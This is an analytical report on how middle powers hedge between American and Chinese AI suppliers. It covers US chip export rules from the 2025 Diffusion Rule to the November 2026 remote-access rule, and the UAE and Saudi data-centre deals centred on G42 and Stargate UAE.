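# Middle-power hedging between the United States and China in AI, and what it does to the race and to safety norms

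## What hedging between the United States and China means in AI

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI models. Other countries want to use those models, but few can supply all the necessary chips, electricity and data centres themselves. Many of their governments therefore deal with both superpowers and try not to commit to either. Kazakhstan has gone further than most. It joined Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, and about three weeks later joined the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China leads, according to Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report.

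Researchers in international relations call this hedging. It also matters to other states. The United States and China each fear that the other will get ahead, which pushes both to build faster and take more risk, a pressure usually called race dynamics. States that trade with both sides might ease that pressure or add to it. They might also carry safety norms from one side to the other. These norms are shared expectations about limiting severe AI risks, such as by testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release.

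### Which states are middle powers

Most of the states in question are middle powers. The Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero used the term in the sixteenth century for states below the great powers that could still stand on their own. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, finds that today there is no agreed definition, threshold of population or GDP, or list of middle powers. Higgott (2026) distinguishes two approaches. One defines middle powers by position, meaning their size, power, population and location. The other, which Higgott helped to develop, defines them by behaviour, as states that build coalitions and work through international institutions on particular problems. Its models were Australia, Canada and the Nordic countries. Higgott now thinks that this picture of the "good international citizen" was always overstated, and that today's middle powers are more pragmatic and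 hedge issue by issue.

Governments differ on whether they want to be called middle powers. Patrick notes that India expects to become a great power and might resist the label, that Brazil prefers "major" or "emerging" power, and that France and the United Kingdom still hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Canada has embraced the label. In a speech at Davos on 20 January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney called on middle powers to unite, and Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) credits the speech with turning a descriptive term into a political doctrine.

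*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test. It counts a jurisdiction as an AI middle power if the jurisdiction hosts no developer of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, but influences how people deploy, buy and regulate them. It sets the frontier at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, a threshold taken from a Californian law. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, but both fell below that threshold on estimates available in July 2026.

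A middle power in AI is a state with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight that does not develop frontier AI on the scale of the United States or China. G20 membership, which Patrick offers as a rough boundary, is a poor test here because it would leave out the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Malaysia, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kazakhstan, each of which has something that the superpowers or their companies want. Kuik Cheng-Chwee, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia, draws a more useful distinction in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*. "Middle states" merely sit between competing powers, while "middle powers" can also start an initiative and get others to build institutions around it. A state in the middle can become a route for smuggled chips without those abilities, but it probably needs them to spread a safety norm.

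### Hedging and its neighbours

Hedging means keeping ties with two rivals at once, and accepting some disadvantages for it, as insurance against depending on either. In AI, a hedging state is a middle power that does this with the United States and China in at least one part of the technology.

Scholars disagree about how much the word "hedging" should cover, and Kuik uses it broadly. In Kuik's account, a state hedges when the stakes are high and the future is uncertain. It signals that it is not taking sides, spreads its economic and strategic ties, and also adopts measures that deliberately offset one another, deferring to a power on one matter and defying it on another. Malaysia is the standard case. In *Explaining Hedging*, Kuik describes Malaysia's defence partnership with the United States as much closer than its defence ties with China, but its diplomatic and development ties with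 China as more varied than those with the United States. Such a broad definition covers many states, and Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, accordingly finds that hedging is the most common behaviour of states that are not great powers.

Others would say this definition covers too many states. Evelyn Goh, another scholar of the region, wrote in 2005 that hedging states "cultivate a middle position that forestalls or avoids having to choose one side". A later article, The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers*, narrows this to behaviour that leaves a state's alignment ambiguous, and concludes that a treaty ally of either power cannot really hedge. Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing Hedging*, exclude any activity that involves no security trade-off, because it reveals nothing about a state's alignment. They define hedging as signalling that creates doubt about how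 far a state shares a great power's security interests, and argue that it is much rarer than most writers suppose.

The related terms are easier to tell apart. *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging* (Kuik and Jamil, 2024) describes balancing as rejecting a rising power and bandwagoning as accepting it. The examples of bandwagoning below follow *Light or Heavy Hedging* (Kuik, 2020), which also explains that non-alignment falls short of hedging because it does not require a state to pursue policies that offset each other.

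| Posture | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Sides with one power against another, chiefly through arms and alliances | Australia, with the United States against China |
| Bandwagoning | Sides with the rising or threatening power, for profit or safety | Cambodia and Laos, which lean towards China |
| Neutrality | Stays out of the rivalry, with no need for offsetting ties | Switzerland, which belongs to no military alliance |
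| Multi-alignment | Forms partnerships with several powers on different issues | India, which meets China in the BRICS group and the United States in the Quad |
| Hedging | Keeps ties with both rivals and pays for a fallback | Malaysia, with American defence ties and Chinese development ties |

The last two rows overlap. Kuik's summary of hedging includes "non-alignment via multi-alignment", and India appears in the literature under both headings. The two differ in purpose. A multi-aligned state may just be choosing the best partner for each job, whereas a hedging state keeps a second partner partly in case the first fails it, even when the second is worse or more expensive.

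For AI, it makes sense to keep Lim and Cooper's requirement that a hedging state give something up, but to drop their restriction to security. South Korea and the Netherlands are treaty allies of the United States, so on a strict reading neither can hedge, yet their alliances don't settle who may buy their chips or chipmaking machines. Requiring a sacrifice also excludes trivial cases, such as a ministry downloading a free Chinese model, which doesn't protect it against any risk. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, argue more generally that if any mixture of engagement and precaution counts, every state hedges and the term stops being useful. They also report two sceptical views, that hedging is little more than prudent diplomacy, and that what looks like a strategy may only be the result of disagreement between ministries.

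That last possibility is hard to rule out from public evidence, because governments almost never say that they hedge. According to Kuik, this is because the word sounds indecisive or two-faced, and because announcing a hedge tells a partner that it is distrusted, which raises the risk the hedge was supposed to lower. Officials instead speak of being "neutral", "equidistant" or "multi-aligned". Observers have to rely on contracts, licences and memberships, which show what a state did but not whether anyone planned the combination.

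### What each superpower supplies

An AI system depends on layers known together as the AI stack: minerals and energy, chips, data centres, models, applications and standards. Since July 2025 the US government has had an explicit policy of exporting the whole stack. Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reported that by mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department had chosen its first 33 packages, each put together by several companies, and planned to open applications for specific export deals on 30 November. But few middle powers want a whole stack from one seller, and the two superpowers are not equally strong in every layer.

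China has more leverage than the United States in the bottom layer of the AI stack. It introduced a licensing regime for rare earths, which chip production and many defence products require, and this let it decide which companies and countries would get them. Beijing suspended the regime after talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2025, according to New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy*. Middle powers are also suppliers in this layer. Kazakhstan, for example, has critical minerals and cheap electricity.

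The American strength is advanced chips. They provide compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and the best come from American designers such as Nvidia. In November 2026 the United States agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Washington also blocks some sales through export controls, which require permission to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. These controls restrict China's access to leading chips and chipmaking machinery, so Chinese suppliers have less to offer at the top of the market. However, the United States depends on foreign companies to produce its chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, and the Dutch company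 ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced ones. ASML is the clearest example of a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can stop everyone else by withholding what they make.

Both American and Chinese companies supply data centres and cloud services, with the Americans ahead. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, and in 2026 Kazakhstan signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley". Alibaba has a data-centre venture in the UAE, and Huawei built much of the UAE's 5G network. China also finances the infrastructure around computing through the Belt and Road Initiative, its global infrastructure programme, and the Digital Silk Road, the programme's digital counterpart. Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment in their country at a record $2.8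 billion in 2025, but that figure covers all industries and doesn't measure development lending. It is much harder to establish how much Chinese state finance goes into AI abroad than how much an American chip deal is worth.

American and Chinese models reach foreign users in different ways. The strongest American models are proprietary, so customers pay to use them on the developer's terms and never hold a copy. China leads in open-weight models, the best known being Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. Their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. A government that runs Qwen on its own servers needs nothing more from Alibaba until it wants the next version, and nobody can take the current one away. These models also appeal to users in the United States. Airbnb's customer-service agent, for example, relies heavily on Qwen, which the company's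 chief executive called fast and cheap.

Countries tend to get their AI applications from the same supplier as their models. The UAE agreed to make ChatGPT available nationwide as part of its partnership with the United States, while China promised in its "AI+" plan of August 2025 to help developing countries build their own AI capabilities. An American executive order makes foreign adoption of US technical standards and governance models a goal, and under the White House's plan, officials are to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. China does more of its persuading through the United Nations and now through WAICO.

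The American offer is strongest in hardware, where each new generation requires another licence and shipment, while the Chinese offer is strongest in models that are free to copy and in cheap infrastructure. The two offers are largely complementary, which is an important reason why so many states mix them. A buyer of American chips who runs a Chinese model on them has not necessarily rejected either country's offer.

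### Four strategies, and why one country can follow several

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sorts middle powers' options into four. A state can specialise, making itself indispensable in one segment, as the Netherlands has with ASML and Taiwan with TSMC. To do this, it must invest heavily, guess correctly where the technology is going, and keep what it builds. The paper treats Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 as a major strategic loss for the United Kingdom. A state can also align, committing to one superpower's technology in return for access, speed and lower costs. It then has few alternatives if its patron's priorities change, and it loses access to what the other bloc controls.

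States can also share sovereignty by pooling money, rules and bargaining power. The European Union has gone furthest, with joint supercomputers and a common AI Act, though its members still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies. Or a state can hedge by combining technology from several foreign suppliers and building its own capacity where independence matters most. Chatham House thinks hedging suits countries with deep technical expertise and no immediate threat to their existence. Hedging is expensive because somebody has to make rival suppliers' systems work together, and it may draw suspicion from all the suppliers.

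The four categories overlap. ASML's monopoly is a specialisation, but it also gives the Netherlands something to sell to both sides. Classifying by country is also difficult. Chatham House names the UAE as its example of alignment, citing its partnership with OpenAI and its place in the American data-centre network, while the New Lines Institute describes "a clear hedging strategy" there. Both have good evidence, taken from different layers of the technology. G42 sold its Chinese holdings to secure American technology, and the UAE is about as aligned in advanced chips as a non-ally can be. Yet K2 Think, a model from a university in Abu Dhabi, builds on Qwen 2.5, and its developers credit DeepSeek for part of the training method. They trained it on hardware from the American company Cerebras and deployed it through data centres that G42 operates. The UAE is aligned in chips and hedged in models,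 and its telephone network is substantially Chinese.

Chatham House counts Japan among the hedgers, but Japan relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies, and adds domestic firms and Japanese-language models. That description includes no Chinese supplier. Japan is insuring itself against dependence on American companies, which is reasonable but differs from hedging between the United States and China.

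### How hedging could affect the race and carry norms

Hedging might affect the race through six channels, three of which would speed it up. First, the superpowers may offer undecided states better terms, or fewer safeguards, to win them from the rival. Second, controlled chips, or the use of them, may reach the rival through a third state. This worries Washington enough that on 15 November 2026 the export-control agency BIS (2026) issued a rule against remote access to American chips through data centres in third countries, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports new licence requirements for five more countries. Third, Gulf money and Kazakh electricity may give developers computing power they would otherwise have lacked. Some of that capacity may not be additional, and *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy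 and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the American programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The other three channels might restrain the superpowers. Each may hold back if both rely on suppliers and customers they would lose in a full break. A superpower also has more to lose from coercing a state that can turn to another seller. Finally, states with ties to both can keep up shared forums where American and Chinese officials still meet.

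Success in spreading a safety norm between the blocs is hard to define. Take the expectation that developers test a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. At the lowest level, success means that both governments sign the same text endorsing such tests. At the next, evaluators on both sides run comparable tests and could understand each other's results. The most demanding level is a change in what frontier developers do, so that a company in California and a company in Hangzhou each delay or alter a release because of what the test found. The levels need not come in that order, since engineers can copy a useful test without any declaration. Governments can also sign a declaration that has no effect on engineers' work. At every level, crediting a middle power also requires some reason to think that the norm would not have spread without it.

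*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) gives the most developed argument that middle powers could hedge successfully between the United States and China. Tran argues that even developers only partly understand how their models work, and that neither superpower can credibly verify the other's capabilities or promises. Authority therefore moves from people who can explain a model to institutions that can audit and certify it. A technically competent state with good ties to both sides is well placed to run such institutions. Tran finds South Korea, Singapore and India using three strategies: delay and hedging, selective alignment, and "normative intermediation", which amounts to translating between rival systems of rules.

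The argument applies mainly to the middle level, technical practice, and the institutions it needs are still weak. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty AI middle-power jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. Such a body can still develop a good test and share it with Washington and Beijing, but it cannot make anyone use it.

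Changing developers' conduct is harder still, because foreign companies build the models these states govern, and the states can neither license nor tax them. Market access might give the states leverage, but Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether it does. One view is that compliance in AI is divisible, meaning that a company can give a strict market better documentation while selling it the same model as everywhere else. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and because making a separate model for each market is expensive, a developer that accepts the code for Europe would tend to apply it everywhere.

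## The US chip export rule of January 2025 and the deals that replaced it

Middle powers have little leverage over the companies that build frontier models. The United States has much more leverage over middle powers because it can block them from buying chips. In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to apply that leverage through a single worldwide system, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule). BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration withdrew it two days before the deadline.

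The rule's caps therefore never stopped a shipment. The rule still matters here because it set out what a state would have had to do to get more American chips, and which Chinese ties its companies would have had to drop. The dispute over it also produced the best-known prediction about hedging states, that restricting their access to American chips would push them toward China.

### Three tiers and a national cap

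Since 2022, American chip controls had focused on China and a limited group of other countries. The new rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement depending on a country's tier. The top tier was the United States and eighteen partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands (BIS, 2025). Companies based in these countries could import the chips almost freely. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and officials would normally refuse licences for exports to them.

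Every other country was in the middle tier, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) put it. The tier included the UAE, Malaysia, Singapore, Kazakhstan and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. The limits depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it operated, so a Malaysian firm that opened a data centre in Germany would still have faced middle-tier limits.

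BIS measured those limits in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

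Officials would normally approve applications below the cap and would refuse those above it. For scale, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis alone held 100,000 H100s in late 2024.

The cap did not cover small purchases or weaker chips. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS applied this limit to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small. Rhodium Group noted that the cap left out weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20. A country that had used up its H100 allowance could therefore have kept buying H20s.

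The rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights, a model's trained parameters. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less capable than the best open one, so the control would have loosened each time a developer released a stronger open model.

### How companies could get more

Large data-centre operators could avoid the national cap by getting an authorisation from BIS. Companies from top-tier countries could apply for "universal" status, which let them build in most of the world as long as they placed no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any single country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

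Companies from the middle tier could apply for "national" status separately for each country. Their allowance rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that BIS set this schedule one generation behind what it thought necessary for training the most advanced models. A middle-tier company could therefore have become a large provider of AI services, but not a frontier developer. Authorised companies also had to agree not to train closed models above the control threshold outside the top tier.

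To qualify, an applicant had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and have an outside assessor check its compliance every year. It had to account for its chips twice a year, disclose its customers, and show that it could prove the chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. It also had to make sure that nobody used the chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

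The conditions on China were the hardest for a hedging state. A company had to end any dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, and on equipment that American telecoms regulators had listed as a security risk, which includes Huawei's. It had to report joint ventures with Chinese companies and nearly all Chinese shareholdings. It and its parent company also had to follow American limits on investing in Chinese technology, as though they were American. These terms applied only to the company and its corporate group, so a state could have kept Huawei's 5G network. But where a sovereign wealth fund owned the data-centre company, the investment limits would have applied to the fund too. The state could still have hedged, but not through the companies that ran its largest AI data centres.

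Governments could also negotiate a doubling of their national cap by aligning their export controls, technology security and clean-energy policies with Washington's. One passage of the rule also required such an arrangement for companies to get national status, while another only allowed officials to ask for assurances.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, the rule stays in force until the end of 2027, Malaysia signs an arrangement with Washington, and one Malaysian data-centre company obtains national status. An American cloud company that owns a million H100s or their equivalent then puts as many as it can in Malaysia.

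| Route | Condition | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic national cap | None beyond ordinary licences | 50,000 |
| Doubling of the cap | Arrangement between governments | 50,000 |
| One Malaysian company with national status | Security standards and no dependence on Chinese equipment | 320,000 |
| One American company with universal status | 7 percent of its million chips | 70,000 |
| Total | | 490,000 |

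BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips for authorised companies did not count against the national cap, so the amounts can be added together. Small orders would have increased the total further, and a second authorised Malaysian company would have added another 320,000 chips. The figure of 50,000 that dominated public discussion was therefore the limit for a country that agreed to nothing. A country that cooperated could have imported almost ten times as many, most of them held by companies that had cut their dependence on Chinese hardware.

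### The case for the rule and the case against it

The rule's defenders worried first about computing power leaking to China. Data-centre companies go where electricity is cheap and governments offer incentives, and Harithas (2025) pointed out in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that such places may not share American priorities and are hard to insulate from Beijing. A cap limits how much computing power can end up in Chinese hands this way, even if a host country polices its data centres badly. The White House also wanted to keep frontier training in the United States while making sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

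The other argument was about leverage. A few days before the withdrawal, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described chip export policy as a balance among control, promotion of American products and leverage for deals between countries. A government has a reason to bargain with Washington only if it cannot already buy all the chips it wants. The rule would have given the United States that leverage over nearly every middle power at once.

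Critics thought the rule would drive customers away. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) warned of a two-tier world order and said the rule might achieve the opposite of what its designers intended. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that middle-tier countries would conclude that they could not rely on American supply and would turn to China. Chip companies objected to the lost sales, and EU officials feared for access to chips because the rule split the EU's single market in two.

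The Trump administration sided with the critics. According to the law firm O'Melveny, BIS cited industry's complaints that the rule suppressed innovation, impeded access to foreign markets, and hampered diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. BIS promised a replacement, but its announcement gave no timetable or details, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025).

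Both sides had a point, but they were talking about different buyers. A university or hospital that wanted a few hundred chips would hardly have noticed the rule. A government planning a data centre with 200,000 chips would have had to choose between the United States and China for that part of its technology. The leverage could have worked, or the predicted defection could have happened, only in cases like that.

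### Huawei, country deals and the export programme

BIS withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025 but on the same day issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) reports that the guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and covered everyone who used or sold them, American or not. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably developed or produced these chips with American software or technology obtained unlawfully. American law forbids anyone to deal in goods knowing that an export violation has taken place, so a Malaysian or Emirati data centre that installed Ascend chips could in principle face penalties. BIS's first press release called using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" a violation. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues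 New Guidance* (2025) notes that within days BIS published an updated version, which referred more cautiously to risks.

The United States had therefore dropped its planned limit on chip exports to hedging states and made it legally risky for them to buy Chinese chips. The guidance did not cover Chinese models, so these states could still run Qwen or DeepSeek on Nvidia hardware.

The administration replaced the tiers with bargaining one country at a time. The first large agreements, with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, came in the same week, and Qatar's followed the same pattern in November 2026. Washington could bargain with the Gulf states without the Diffusion Rule because they had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023. Malaysia and Singapore had not needed them, so withdrawing the rule gave up leverage over both countries that the administration partly recovered only in November 2026.

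Hedging can also gain a state more in a negotiated deal than it could under the Diffusion Rule. The rule's terms were public and largely the same for every middle-tier country, so a state had little to gain by mentioning a Chinese offer. In a private negotiation, it may get more chips or lighter conditions if Washington believes it could turn to China instead. The superpowers are therefore more likely to bid against each other than they would have been under the rule, though this does not prove that any particular concession came about this way.

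With the American AI Exports Program, its full-stack export policy of July 2025, the US added export promotion to its bargaining with other countries. Officials choose industry packages and support them with diplomacy and public finance, such as loans and guarantees. The packages must still comply with export controls, so joining the programme doesn't guarantee a chip licence. The programme rewards foreign buyers for taking everything from American suppliers, whereas the Diffusion Rule punished some buyers for also using other suppliers.

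### Sales to China itself

While negotiating with third countries, the administration changed its mind several times about selling chips directly to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier American limits, with about a seventh of the H100's processing performance. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged their companies from buying the chip.

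In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip, with the government taking a 25 percent cut. The H200 matches the H100 in processing performance and has more memory. A final rule from BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of about this class, but did not cover the newer and faster Blackwell chips.

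Exactly a year after BIS published the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited Switzerland to 50,000 H100s partly to keep such chips from reaching China, a Chinese company could apply to buy an equivalent chip itself. The change weakened the argument for limiting other countries' purchases to prevent leakage to China. The argument still had some force, because American officials can choose the buyer and the quantity when they license a sale, but not when chips are smuggled. The change must also have made it harder to persuade the Malaysian or Emirati government to give up Chinese partners for the sake of restrictions that Washington was loosening.

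### The rules for third countries in late 2026

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after BIS stopped enforcing it, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) describes lasting confusion about which parts still applied. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and confirmed that it had "never been enforced". The new rule came as the diversion of chips to China was drawing worldwide attention. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the new rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export control.

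US export rules no longer include tiers or national caps. Whether an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips now depends on the destination, the buyer's headquarters and who will use the computing power.

| Destination or use | Licence required since 19 November 2026? |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, and companies headquartered there, wherever they operate | Yes |
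| Most other countries on two older US control lists, including Kazakhstan, the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for American-headquartered companies, whose suppliers must report the shipments |
| Countries on none of these lists, such as Switzerland | No, unless the buyer or use requires one |
| A data centre anywhere that supplies significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies | Yes, with case-by-case review |

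The rule in the last row closes a gap in the export controls. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which held that renting out computing capacity is not an export. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore legally use the same chip in a data centre in a third country. The new licensing threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, and operators must count use across linked data centres together. Those that already supply more than this have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

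BIS named the five additional countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in them. It also threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export-control system for governments that tolerate evasion. The Diffusion Rule had offered middle-tier governments more chips in return for cooperation, whereas under the November rule they mainly risk losing what they have and must negotiate any reward separately.

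Two parts of the Diffusion Rule survive: an exception for companies that manufacture and store chips, and a provision that extends American jurisdiction to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination. The control on model weights is gone. These rules may change again, since BIS issued the November rule as an interim one and is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

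### Whether the critics' prediction can be tested

If the critics were right, the caps should have led countries to buy more Chinese chips. But no country ever reached a cap that BIS enforced. Between January and May 2025, buyers could only anticipate the rule, and even a government that expected it to last would have had two more years to use up its allowance.

China also had very little to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. Even if Huawei had exported every chip, the total would have matched the basic caps of only four middle-tier countries, and each chip was weaker than an H100. Buyers therefore could not have switched to Chinese hardware in large numbers in 2025, even if they had wanted to. This counts against the critics' prediction in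 the short run, but it doesn't show what would have happened by 2027 or later, when Huawei might have had more to export and the caps would have begun to limit buyers.

The Ascend guidance makes the evidence harder to interpret. If few third countries bought Huawei chips after May 2025, the reason could be that American chips were available, that Huawei had none to spare, or that buyers feared American penalties. The administration changed both the availability of American chips and the risk of penalties on the same day. So the period since then doesn't prove that dropping the caps kept countries in the American camp, or that keeping them would have been harmless, and the prediction in its original form will remain untested.

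A looser version may still be testable. The November 2026 rule requires licences for Malaysia and Indonesia but not, for example, for the Philippines. If Washington refuses or delays many applications, and Huawei's sales then rise there but not in the Philippines, the critics will have some support. The comparison will be imperfect, because BIS picked its five countries for their risk of diversion, and they may already have closer links with Chinese buyers and sellers. Refused customers could instead rent computing power from the American cloud companies that the rule exempts. If most do, pressure on hedging states will have moved business from local data-centre owners to American ones, with little gain for Huawei.

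## Data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The two largest country deals signed as the Diffusion Rule ended were with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both states have cheap energy, public money and empty land, and both had bought a lot of technology from China. The Emirati deal centres on G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

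### How G42 left its Chinese partners

G42 built its early business partly with Chinese companies. In 2020 it opened a coronavirus testing laboratory with the genetics company BGI and ran trials of Sinopharm's vaccine, and it later bought shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. G42 also bought servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Huawei hardware, which Fortune (2023) described as an effort to appease the American government. By early 2024 G42 had sold its shares in Chinese companies.

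In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances that they would develop and use the technology securely and responsibly. The companies did not publish the text of these assurances, so outsiders cannot check whether G42's promises about China went beyond hardware.

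Under the definition used here, G42 had stopped hedging in hardware. Stopping cost it money because it had to replace working equipment.

### The campus and Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS withdrew the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a joint AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus on ten square miles, which would be the largest AI campus outside the United States. It could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

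G42 is building the campus and will operate it with American companies. The agreement reserves the campus's computing power for American "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud services, and for other cloud providers that win approval. The UAE contributes land, electricity and capital to a site that American companies will largely use. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. It also agreed to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

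The first phase of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. Construction began in 2025, and the partners planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The rest of the campus had no confirmed tenants at first. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (September 2025) reported that G42 was still negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. G42 also wanted chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, to depend less on Nvidia. Buying from them would protect G42 against Nvidia's prices and shortages, but not against US government restrictions, because all three companies are American.

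### From licences to exemptions

According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, the May agreement allowed the UAE to buy up to 500,000 chips, which press reports at the time described as a yearly limit. The first licences under the agreement came months later, in autumn 2025, and went to American companies with data centres in the UAE. G42 received none. Microsoft, which also held earlier licences, disclosed that November that it already had chips in the country equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a model released in 2020, and permission to ship the equivalent of another 60,400.

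G42's turn came on 19 November 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, then Nvidia's most advanced chips. The American Bazaar valued 35,000 of them at about $1 billion. To compare this with the planned campus, one can use an estimate from the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) that a gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 chips:

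35,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.07 gigawatts, or 70 megawatts

The chips licensed to G42 would therefore use about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, and 1.4 percent of the whole campus's power. But the licence still exceeded the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for an entire country, which would have allowed the UAE 50,000 H100s over three years. G42's licence covers only 35,000 GB300s, but each has more than twice the processing performance of an H100.

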